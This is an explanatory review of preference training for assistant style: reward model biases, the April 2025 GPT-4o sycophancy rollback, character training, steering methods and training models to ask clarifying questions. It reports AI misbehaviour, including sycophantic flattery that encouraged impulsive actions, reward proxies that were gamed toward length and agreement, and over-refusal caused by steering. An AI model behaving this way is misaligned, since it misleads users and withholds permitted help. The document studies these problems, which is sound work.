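Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a reward model can learn to use length as a substitute for completeness. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models and language model judges on matched pairs of answers, the models chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the answer formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs.

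The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have amplified these modest preferences.

Reward models can be biased against long answers as well as towards them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this with maths answers, which can be made longer or shorter without becoming wrong. An older reward model gave verbose answers higher scores, but some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and gave them lower scores.

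Researchers have tried several remedies for length bias. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes balancing the data so that long and short answers win equally often, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and using ODIN, which trains the reward model to score quality and length separately and then discards the length score. R-DPO, a variant of DPO, adds a length term to the loss. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested R-DPO and a length penalty over repeated rounds of DPO and found that they shortened answers only to a limited extent.

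Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added new pairs to the training data in which the wordy, vague or flattering answer was rejected. This reduced the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with human raters from 39.4% to 32.5%, while roughly maintaining the models' scores on a general benchmark.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each message and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a penalty from each answer's score for every token it used. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence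 rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

Their explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model then scores the unhedged answer as confident. This would be a problem for a medical assistant, because a shorter answer without "unlikely" and "if" may also omit the conditions under which the advice is safe.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none reported enough to rule out such a substitution. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule it out, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer, because the problem appears only in what the model writes after training. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. In their own experiment, sycophancy didn't change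 significantly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

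Thumbs ratings come from the same user who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than using independent raters, since mistaken users tend to prefer answers that repeat their mistake. They haven't tested the conjecture, and OpenAI published no measurements that separate the effect of adding thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the user trial, which had the same weakness as the new reward signal because both depended on whether people liked the answers.

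By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, which was the fastest control available. The change reduced much of the harm but couldn't undo the training. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to treating personality, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to describe known limitations when it announces updates. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, observed that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. It also admitted that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a passage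 Willison quotes in his own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

### Character training

Developers also use preference fine-tuning to give an assistant a whole character, with traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic's method for its Claude models builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises answers against written principles. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Character Training* that neither company has published its full procedure. They developed an open version and released the code, data and models.

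They first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and deliberately malicious ones. The humorous character's constitution includes a willingness to tease gently as long as the teasing stays respectful. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each character.

The next stage uses DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of messages with the constitution in its system prompt, and these become the chosen answers. The model in training answers the same messages without the constitution, and these become the rejected answers. The loss also includes a small supervised term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answers, to discourage solutions where both answers become less probable. Because the two answers in each pair come from different models, they differ in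 more than character, and the smaller model may also pick up the larger one's facts, mistakes and habits.

In the last stage, the model generates its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long biography covering its character and values, a thousand times each. It also has 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

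Maiya and colleagues tested whether models keep a character when told to drop it. They added instructions to 500 messages, using eight different wordings, that told the model to stop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then tried to identify which of the eleven characters had written each answer. Characters set by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Activation steering preserved the character well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average.

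Another test started a conversation with an answer from the original model and then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more." The earlier answer pulls the model back toward its old manner. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

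The self-written data clearly helped, but this test covers only a second turn. Maintaining the style could be much harder when a user spends an hour pushing for a different one. Resistance to changing style could also inconvenience a deployer who has good reason to ask for another.

Maiya and colleagues report that character-trained models also wrote more coherent answers than prompted ones, winning 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had written the chosen answers used in training, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges risks circularity and suggest adding human raters.

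They conclude that training had little effect on general ability, except with the malicious character. Most of their benchmark results support this, and some scores rose. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with one designed to tell hard truths for the good of humanity. Llama's score changed less, and Gemma's rose slightly. Qwen's fall of about seven points deserves more attention than the paper gives it, especially for a character meant to be candid.

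### Making the trade-off adjustable

During training, all these methods fix one balance between warmth, brevity and other aims. A deployer who wants a different balance would have to train the model again, unless the model takes the balance as an input.

Reward-conditioned training puts each answer's reward scores in the prompt during fine-tuning, so the deployer can later ask for particular scores. SteerLM does much the same with attribute ratings, and Rewards-in-Context extends the method to several rewards at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *VSPO* that methods that adjust the reward still have the usual difficulties of designing and scaling rewards.

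Controllable preference optimization applies a similar idea to comparisons. The prompt contains a requested level $c$, and the better answer is the one whose score is closer to it. For example, if one answer scores 5 for warmth and another scores 2, the first is better when the request is for 5, and the second is better when the request is for 2. Without the request in the prompt, these two comparisons would contradict each other and their effects on training would cancel. Including $c$ lets the model satisfy both, but only if its answers depend on $c$. The quality of the control therefore also depends on the scores. If a scorer confuses warmth with agreement, requesting more warmth will produce more agreement.

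VSPO, or vector-steered policy optimization, addresses a different problem. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model writes. If a style appears in 1% of a model's answers and GRPO samples answers in groups of eight, about 92% of the groups won't contain the style.

VSPO uses activation steering to produce those examples. Zhang and colleagues take 200 of the model's own answers, have a stronger model rewrite each one both toward and away from the wanted style, and average the difference in activations to get a direction. During training, the model answers each question several times with different amounts of this direction added, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for an answer steered by an amount $s$ is

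$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \alpha s$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ depends on whether the answer is right and $\alpha$ sets the importance of style. With $\alpha = 1$ and one point for a right answer, a right answer steered by 0.3 gets 1.3, a right answer steered by −0.3 gets 0.7, and a wrong answer steered by 0.3 gets only 0.3. GRPO then makes the high-scoring answers more probable in the model without steering.

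The style part of the reward depends on how strongly the developer steered the model, not on the style of the resulting answer. Training therefore doesn't need a judge to score style, but it will reward the wrong style if the steering direction doesn't produce the intended one.

One experiment trained Qwen3-4B to explain its reasoning on MMLU-Pro questions as an expert would. Another model rated how expert each explanation was, giving higher scores for more professional language and more compact reasoning.

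| Training | Expert style | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 44.0% |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3% |
| The same, followed by GRPO | 29.1 | 71.6% |
| GRPO with a style reward | 30.6 | 63.5% |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4% |

VSPO also rewards right answers, so the rise from 44% doesn't mean that expert style makes a model more accurate. It is more useful to compare VSPO with the other trained models, where it had both the strongest style and the highest accuracy. On the MATH benchmark, its style score was only slightly higher than that of fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers (46.1 compared with 43.1), but its accuracy was almost ten points higher.

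Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the models resist misleading statements from the user. The original model got 23.6% of questions right, and the VSPO model got 64.2%. For concise reasoning on MMLU-Pro, VSPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an average of 2,345 tokens, while a length penalty reached 59.1% with 2,617 tokens.

However, VSPO doesn't let the deployer adjust the style. Steering is used only during training, so the finished model has whatever balance the developer chose through $\alpha$ and the steering direction. A deployer who wanted both expert and elementary explanations would need two trained models or a further control signal. The experiments also used questions with known answers, which made correctness easy to reward. For advice to a worried person, the correctness reward would usually have to come from raters or a reward model, and their preferences for longer answers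 and for agreement with the user would become part of the reward.

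## Training a model to ask before it answers

Asking questions spans several turns, whereas warmth or brevity can show in a single answer. A question is useful only once the user has replied and the model has used the reply.

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a question costs the user 0.1 in time and effort. A model that answers the likelier reading at once gets 0.6 on average. If it asks first and then answers correctly, it gets $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. More generally, asking is better when

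$$q - c > p$$

where $p$ is the chance that an immediate answer is right, $q$ is the chance that the answer is right after the user's reply, and $c$ is the cost of the question. If the likelier reading had a probability of 95%, the question would cost more than it gained. The same is true at 60% if the model handles replies so badly that it is right only 65% of the time after asking.

The usual preference data contains no information about $q$ because raters see only the next turn. If raters split 60 to 40 over what the request means, the 60% who share the model's reading choose a complete, correct answer over a question that hasn't helped them yet. The other 40% choose the question. In the Bradley-Terry model, this split corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$ in favor of answering. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF then multiplies the odds of answering immediately by $e^{0.405/0.1}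 \approx 57$. A model that asked half the time before training would ask less than 2% of the time afterwards.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that real preference data has this bias, with raters favouring complete answers that presume too much. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini both answered a question about "football" without checking which sport the user meant.

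### How often models ask

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three datasets, which covered emotional support, English teaching and persuasion. For each turn taken by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message.

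In the emotional support conversations, 27.9% of people's messages were follow-up questions, compared with 10.8% of GPT-3.5's. Requests for clarification made up 3.1% of people's messages and none of GPT-3.5's. The gap in follow-up questions was much smaller in the teaching conversations, at 12.0% for people and 11.6% for GPT-3.5.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B in stages to look for a cause. Follow-up questions made up 20.0% of its messages in the support conversations after supervised fine-tuning and 16.0% after DPO. The margins of error overlap, but the model's agreement with people about when to ask also fell steadily during DPO. In the preference data, the preferred answers also contained questions less often than the rejected ones (13.8% compared with 18.4%).

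More recently, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a benchmark that labels each question as ambiguous or not. GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous questions, and Llama 3.1 8B on 16%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants ask.

A model told to ask more questions tends to ask too many. When Shaikh and colleagues added such an instruction, GPT-3.5 went from asking follow-up questions in 10.8% of its messages to 42.3%, well above the human rate. They call the improvement in its agreement with people minimal. That seems too harsh for follow-up questions, where Cohen's kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two people. For clarifying questions, agreement stayed at about zero.

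### Training on what a question leads to

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the questions that made a good final answer more likely. They paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with 110 invented people, giving 25,500 combinations. GPT-4 read each person's description and wrote a personalised target answer $g$. Mistral 7B, the model being trained, didn't see the description and had to question another model that played the person.

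For each request $t$, Mistral held ten conversations of up to three turns. Andukuri and colleagues kept the conversation $s$ with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

which is the one after which the original model gives the target answer the highest probability. They fine-tuned the original model on the questions from these conversations, then repeated the process with the improved model.

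One of the invented people is an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. Her target answer about job interviews recommends checking the internet connection, so a question about where she lives makes that answer more probable. But the answer also mentions mysterious letters she has been receiving, so the method would also reward a question that got her to mention the letters, even though that wouldn't help with her interview.

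After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of new tasks. With other models playing the user, the best win rates were 65% and 62%. Much of the gain seems to come from making better use of the replies rather than asking better questions. When the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons.

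Andukuri and colleagues also had to train the model on its own final answers. Without this training, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's target answers instead taught the model to make up personal details, because those answers contained details that the conversation had never revealed.

In STaR-GATE, the researchers set the number of turns, so the model doesn't learn whether to ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi train a model to make that decision, using labels taken from simulated later turns. Their data is search queries with one or more accepted answers, where each accepted answer represents a user who wants it. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulated user replies to each question, and a second model gives the final answer.

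A response's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If three users mean one thing and two mean another, a direct answer can score at most 0.6 and a good question scores 1. The higher-scoring response is preferred in each DPO pair, and ties go to the direct answer. This tie rule is the only penalty for asking, so a question is preferred if it helps even one more user than the direct answer does.

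The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answers and the answers users wanted.

| Training | How often it asks | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | Never | 24.8 |
| Questions ranked by a single-turn reward model | Always | 30.9 |
| Questions ranked by later turns | Always | 36.5 |
| Free to ask or answer, ranked by later turns | 57% | 29.1 |

Labels from later turns clearly produced more useful questions than single-turn rewards did. But always asking also raised F1 on unambiguous queries, which should need no clarification, from 31.2 to 42.9. One possible reason is that the simulated user knows the right answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi discard replies that state it outright, but the remaining replies could still contain hints that a real person, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

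The model improved less at deciding when to ask. A Llama 2 version's choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same number of questions. It was somewhat better at choosing to answer when its direct answer would be right (61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices).

### Rewarding whole conversations

CollabLLM extends the idea to longer tasks. To score one response, Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. They average the reward of these continuations, where the reward of a conversation is

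$$R = S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + E$$

Here $S$ scores the final document, code or solution. The middle term penalises text that the user has to read or write, and $E$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

Suppose a conversation that opens with a question gets $S = 0.8$, a length penalty of 0.3 and an engagement rating of $E = 0.9$, for a total of 1.4. One that opens with a full draft gets $S = 0.7$, a penalty of 0.4 and $E = 0.5$, for a total of 0.8. Two thirds of the difference comes from the engagement rating. If the judge gives higher engagement ratings just because the model asks questions, training will reward asking even when it doesn't help.

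One of the paper's coding examples shows why the reward should account for later turns. The user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model asks about such choices first. A reward based only on the correctness of the next message gives both responses zero, because one is wrong and the other contains no code. When the reward includes simulated later turns, the question scores higher.

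Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Pass rates on coding problems rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on hard maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. In document writing, similarity to the target article rose from 35.0 to 36.8 BLEU. The reported average improvement of 18.5% is relative, and the absolute gains are about two to four points.

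They also ran a study with 201 crowd workers, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder form of the problem, and one person had to repeat information.

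On the benchmark of ambiguous questions, training raised the share of questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%. But it also asked about 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%. As a rough estimate using the values from the opening example, each extra question about an ambiguous request gains 0.3 and each needless one loses 0.1, so the trained model does better overall if more than about 14% of requests are ambiguous. This threshold depends heavily on how much users mind being asked. If every question lost 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would rise to about 60%.

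### MediQ and simulated patients

Medicine is a natural setting for studying how models ask questions, because patients rarely know which details matter. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned existing medical questions into simulated consultations. It has two datasets: iMedQA, drawn from a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and iCRAFT-MD, drawn from 140 dermatology cases. A model in the role of the doctor's assistant starts with only the patient's age, gender and main complaint. At each turn, it either chooses an answer or questions a patient simulated by GPT-3.5, which replies by selecting facts from the case record. About 89% of the statements in these replies were consistent with the record.

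Simply allowing a model to ask questions made it less accurate. On iMedQA, GPT-3.5 got 45.6% of cases right from the initial information alone, 42.2% when a prompt let it ask questions, and 55.8% with the complete record. Most models usually asked nothing, and when GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for things the record didn't contain. Removing the repeated questions and rewriting the dialogue as a paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 points, so part of the problem was poor use of the replies.

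Li, Balachandran and colleagues got better results by separating the decision to ask a question from the task of writing it. Before each turn, the model explained and rated its confidence, and it asked a question only if the rating was too low. The best version reached 50.2%.

### ALFA

A model has to ask good questions as well as ask them at the right time. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALFA, a method that splits "good question" into six attributes. Three apply to any subject: clarity, focus on a specific gap in the information, and whether the person can be expected to answer. The other three are clinical: medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and avoiding leading wording that could bias the diagnosis.

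Their 17,000 clinical interactions are threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where both verified professionals and lay people respond to health questions. They used 4,463 of the follow-up questions in these threads for training. For each attribute, Llama 3.1 405B rewrote each question once to improve it and once to make it worse. Three versions make three pairs, so the total is

$$4{,}463 \times 6 \times 3 = 80{,}334$$

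which accounts for the 80,000 preference pairs in the paper's summary. GPT-4o then checked whether each rewrite had changed the attribute in the intended direction, and the researchers removed the 13.9% of pairs that failed.

The main version of ALFA uses DPO to train a separate model on each attribute's pairs, then averages the weights of the six models. Other versions use PPO or combine the attributes earlier, by pooling the pairs or averaging the reward models.

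The ALFA paper measured diagnostic accuracy by running its trained models in MediQ's simulator on 302 new cases. Each case came from a Reddit thread, which OpenAI's o1 turned into a patient record and a multiple-choice question. Medical professionals reviewed nearly all of the cases, and their majority choice matched o1's answer 88.6% of the time. The simulated patient could reveal only what was in the thread. ALFA supplied the questions, but an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B decided when to stop asking and chose the final answer, so the experiment doesn't test ALFA's ability to decide when to ask.

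| Model that writes the questions | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the human questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Preference-tuned on "better or worse" overall | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| ALFA | 87.8% | 88.1% |

ALFA reduced the original 8B model's diagnostic error rate from 27.5% to 11.9%, a reported fall of 56.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the human questions had already reduced the rate to 14.9%, so ALFA's further gain was three points, or nine cases out of 302, which could partly be chance. In the 3B model, ALFA's gain over fine-tuning was nearly nine points, which is stronger evidence for the method.

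For the 64.4% win rate, GPT-4o compared a question from ALFA with one from the original model and chose the better one, without seeing what either would lead to. In a separate comparison by medical professionals, the 3B version of ALFA and the model trained on overall quality both had a win rate of 59.4%.

Questions that judges prefer can be less useful for diagnosis. GPT-4o preferred the questions from the version trained with PPO and averaged reward models in 98% of comparisons, and medical professionals strongly preferred them too. Yet that version's diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%, below the 87.8% of the main 3B version. Li, Mun and colleagues point out that a thread contains only what the original responders asked about, so the simulated patient can't answer a better question they didn't ask. That explanation is plausible, but the result also shows why judging a question in isolation is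 a poor substitute for following the whole conversation.

The attributes seem to matter, since leaving out the one on leading wording lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 87.8% to 81.8%, the largest drop from removing any single attribute. The paper's examples are less persuasive. In one, a patient asks whether four large vitamin D injections in four weeks are too much. The model trained on overall quality asks whether the patient will be tested again in eight weeks, and ALFA asks whether this was the only issue found. The researchers consider ALFA's question more logical, but neither question addresses the patient's worry about the dose.

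The generalisation test used MediQ's version of MedQA, whose questions were not in ALFA's training data. The 3B ALFA models generally matched or beat the model trained on overall quality. This shows some transfer from forum posts to harder clinical cases, but the subject was still medicine and the patient was still simulated. The test did not measure whether ALFA would ask good questions about other subjects, such as a tenancy dispute or a pension.

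### What asking costs the user

Simulated users reply to every question, never leave, and often have the relevant facts written in their instructions. A real person might not know when a symptom started, or might give up after the second question. The CollabLLM study involved real people, but it paid them and required at least eight turns, so it couldn't measure how many would have left early. Questions can also lead people to reveal more than they need to, a risk Shaikh and colleagues raise for emotional support in particular.

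Zhang, Knox and Choi note that when a request has only a few likely interpretations, it may be better to answer all of them than to ask which one the user meant. In the 60/40 example, if the extra text lowers the answer's value by 0.05, an answer that covers both interpretations is worth 0.95, more than asking first. The "asks first" reply about paracetamol covers both cases as well as asking, so the person gets the warning even if they never reply.

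## Measuring style control and comparing the methods

Developers need to test separately whether a style appears on new subjects, whether the model stays accurate while using it, and whether it lasts through a long conversation. A model could keep a patient tone on every subject and still give wrong answers, or it could answer correctly but lose the tone after ten turns.

### Three separate tests

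To test whether a style holds on new subjects, a developer scores it on topics that were absent from training. This difference between training and test data is called distribution shift. To test whether the style affects accuracy, the developer asks the same questions with the style on and off and compares the number of right answers. To test whether the style lasts, the developer needs to score every turn of long conversations, some with cooperative users and some with users who push for a different style.

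A long conversation alone doesn't test whether a style holds up when a user objects to it. In Xu and Sheng's long dialogues, the system prompt failed only because it dropped out of the context window. Repeating it at every turn kept the style, but the repeated text took up 40% of the window and filled it by turn 23. Their weight edit kept the style in over 98% of answers without using any context. The dialogues mixed small talk with long questions, so they did not test how either method handles objections.

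Bao and colleagues tested resistance by steering models toward a concept, then having GPT-4o-mini add requirements to the user's message that would suppress it. Written steering instructions held up worst, and a vector added at every token held up best. Resistance isn't always desirable, so a developer should decide beforehand which requests, such as one to get to the point, should change the style.

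### How to score a style

A program can easily count words, hedges or questions and get the same result every time, but it measures only what its rule covers. For instance, the grade-level formulas that Dong and colleagues used don't measure whether a six-year-old would understand the ideas.

Trained classifiers can measure traits that are hard to define by rule, but they can also respond to incidental features of their training examples. A related method scores an answer by comparing it with reference texts. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2024) measured a preference for luxury by how much closer an answer was to Yelp reviews of expensive businesses than to reviews of cheap ones. A list of camping supplies could score well because it was worded like a restaurant review.

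Language models can rate almost any trait from a description, but their ratings often mix several qualities. Xu and Sheng asked GPT-4 for one score out of ten that covered helpfulness, accuracy, detail and adherence to the style. An answer that followed the style but contained a mistake could therefore get the same score as a correct answer that didn't follow it. Model judges also have biases, such as the preference for flattering answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

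Human ratings are closer to what a deployer cares about, but raters often disagree about style, as HelpSteer2's raters did about verbosity. People may also like an answer whose facts they can't check. A separate problem is that a warmth score may not measure warmth. Using two measures with different weaknesses gives some protection, provided researchers report both results instead of averaging them.

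### The control–capability curve

Most methods have a strength setting. To draw a control–capability curve, a developer raises the strength in steps and measures both the style and an unrelated ability at each step. One method is better than another if it keeps more of the ability at the same level of style. Comparing methods at only one setting each can reverse the ranking, because one may be running at a higher strength.

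Dong and colleagues' results give a rough curve for Qwen-2.5-14B. They amplified the system prompt by a factor $\alpha$ and measured how far the model's writing was from the requested reading level. In a separate test, they measured its maths accuracy when it played a strong student.

| Amplification $\alpha$ | Distance from requested reading level | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 grades | 92.5% |
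| 1 | 2.1 grades | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1.8 grades | 75.5% |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 brings the writing 1.3 grades closer to the target and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 brings the writing only another 0.3 grades closer and lowers accuracy by another 14.5 points. In the 32-billion-parameter version, $\alpha = 2$ gave worse results than $\alpha = 1$ on both measures. The comparison is approximate because the two columns come from different system prompts, but it supports Dong and colleagues' advice to start with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.

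Setting the strength too high can make a model worse at following even the instruction itself. On IFEval, which checks requirements such as length and format, Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.3% at $\alpha = 1$, then fell to 76.7% at $\alpha = 2$.

A developer can sometimes get a better curve by changing what the method amplifies. Amplifying the difference from a generic assistant prompt made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many questions within its assigned field. Dong and colleagues then replaced the generic prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. At $\alpha = 2$, the model accepted 97.1% of questions within its field, up from 43.9% with the generic prompt. It also refused 55.3% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 17.9% without amplification. However, it refused only 3.5% of off-topic questions written to trick it, down from 30.4% with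 the generic prompt.

Some benchmarks summarize the trade-off in one score. AxBench rates an answer's use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency, each from 0 to 2, and takes the harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give an overall score of 1.0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.5, so strong use of the concept can't make up for broken text. When Bao and colleagues steered every token of the prompt in Qwen2.5-32B, the concept rating reached 1.58 but the overall score was only 0.88. Steering just four tokens lowered the concept rating to 1.33 but raised the overall score to 1.16. This score doesn't replace a test of accuracy, because a fluent, relevant answer can still state the wrong dose.

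### Activation steering against a written instruction

Bao and colleagues also measured accuracy on short versions of a maths test and a knowledge test while steering the model. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-32B, using the better of their two training objectives for steering.

| Method | AxBench score | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 97.0% | 74.0% |
| Written instruction | 1.06 | 93.4% | 63.8% |
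| Vector at four prompt tokens | 1.10 | 79.2% | 59.2% |
| Vector at every token | 0.98 | 6.9% | 39.2% |

The vector at four tokens slightly beat the written instruction on AxBench but lost far more accuracy in maths. Adding a vector at every token nearly destroyed the model's ability to do maths. The awkward task of working an unrelated concept into a maths answer can't explain this collapse, because the written instruction imposed it too. The written instruction also got the highest steering score on those maths questions, 1.47 compared with 0.90 for the vector at every token.

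The ranking of the methods on AxBench depends on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the four-token vector scored 0.80 and the written instruction 0.70, while in Gemma-2-9B the vector scored 0.91 and the instruction 1.08. The simplest kind of steering direction, an average difference between contrasting examples, scored only about 0.3 in both models.

AxBench doesn't cover chat style. In Xu and Sheng's comparison, system prompts produced the requested style most often, and the judge gave their answers an average quality score of 7.62, compared with 7.13 for the weight edit and 7.71 for DPO. Applying DPO after the weight edit gave the best quality score, 7.95, with the style present in 96% of answers.

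The weight edit did better than the system prompt when Xu and Sheng mixed styles. The prompt produced mixed styles 75% of the time, while the edit produced them 95% of the time for pessimistic and poetic writing and 92% for poetic writing with emoji. The edit was less successful with detailed roles. Its portrayal of a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids was inconsistent and lacked the expertise that prompting produced.

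The results are also sensitive to the strength of the edit. The best values were between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on the style. At 1.0, the style appeared in only 45% of answers and quality fell to 5.23. The drop in quality is odd, because a weaker edit should do less damage. Measurements at more strengths might explain it.

### MAT-STEER against prompting, SFT and DPO

Adding several steering directions at once can make them interfere. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, address this with MAT-STEER, which decides at each token of the user's message how much of each direction to add. For an activation $a$ and attributes $t$, the new activation is

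$$a' = a + \sum_t G_t(a)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(a) = \sigma(w_t \cdot a + b_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the learned direction for an attribute and $G_t$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. MAT-STEER then rescales $a'$ to the length of the original activation.

MAT-STEER's training moves the activations of bad answers toward the distribution of good-answer activations. It also penalises overlapping directions and open gates on good answers, which would change those answers. Removing the penalty for changing good answers lowered the TruthfulQA score the most, from 61.9% to 57.4%. In a separate test, MAT-STEER changed an average of 3.9 tokens in toxic sentences and 0.6 in neutral ones.

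Nguyen and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B using multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias. They included worked examples in the baseline prompts and used LoRA for both kinds of fine-tuning. LITO performed best among the earlier steering methods they tested.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Prompting with examples | 55.3% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
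| SFT | 54.0% | 55.5% | 57.3% |
| DPO | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| LITO | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| MAT-STEER | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

MAT-STEER also scored 60.1% on TruthfulQA with a tenth of the training examples, more than SFT or DPO scored with all of them. On FaithEval, which contains questions with misleading background text and wasn't used in training, it scored 56.9%, compared with 51.2% for DPO and 48.7% for prompting. This comparison tests transfer to new data for truthfulness, not tone.

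A second experiment compared the methods' full answers to HelpSteer prompts. MAT-STEER's answers beat those from prompting in 67.6% of comparisons, those from DPO in 62.9% and those from SFT in 59.8%. GPT-4o scored each answer on HelpSteer's five attributes, which include complexity and verbosity, and the answer with the higher average won. An answer could therefore win by being longer and more complicated, so the win rates don't show whether MAT-STEER can produce a brief answer when someone wants one.

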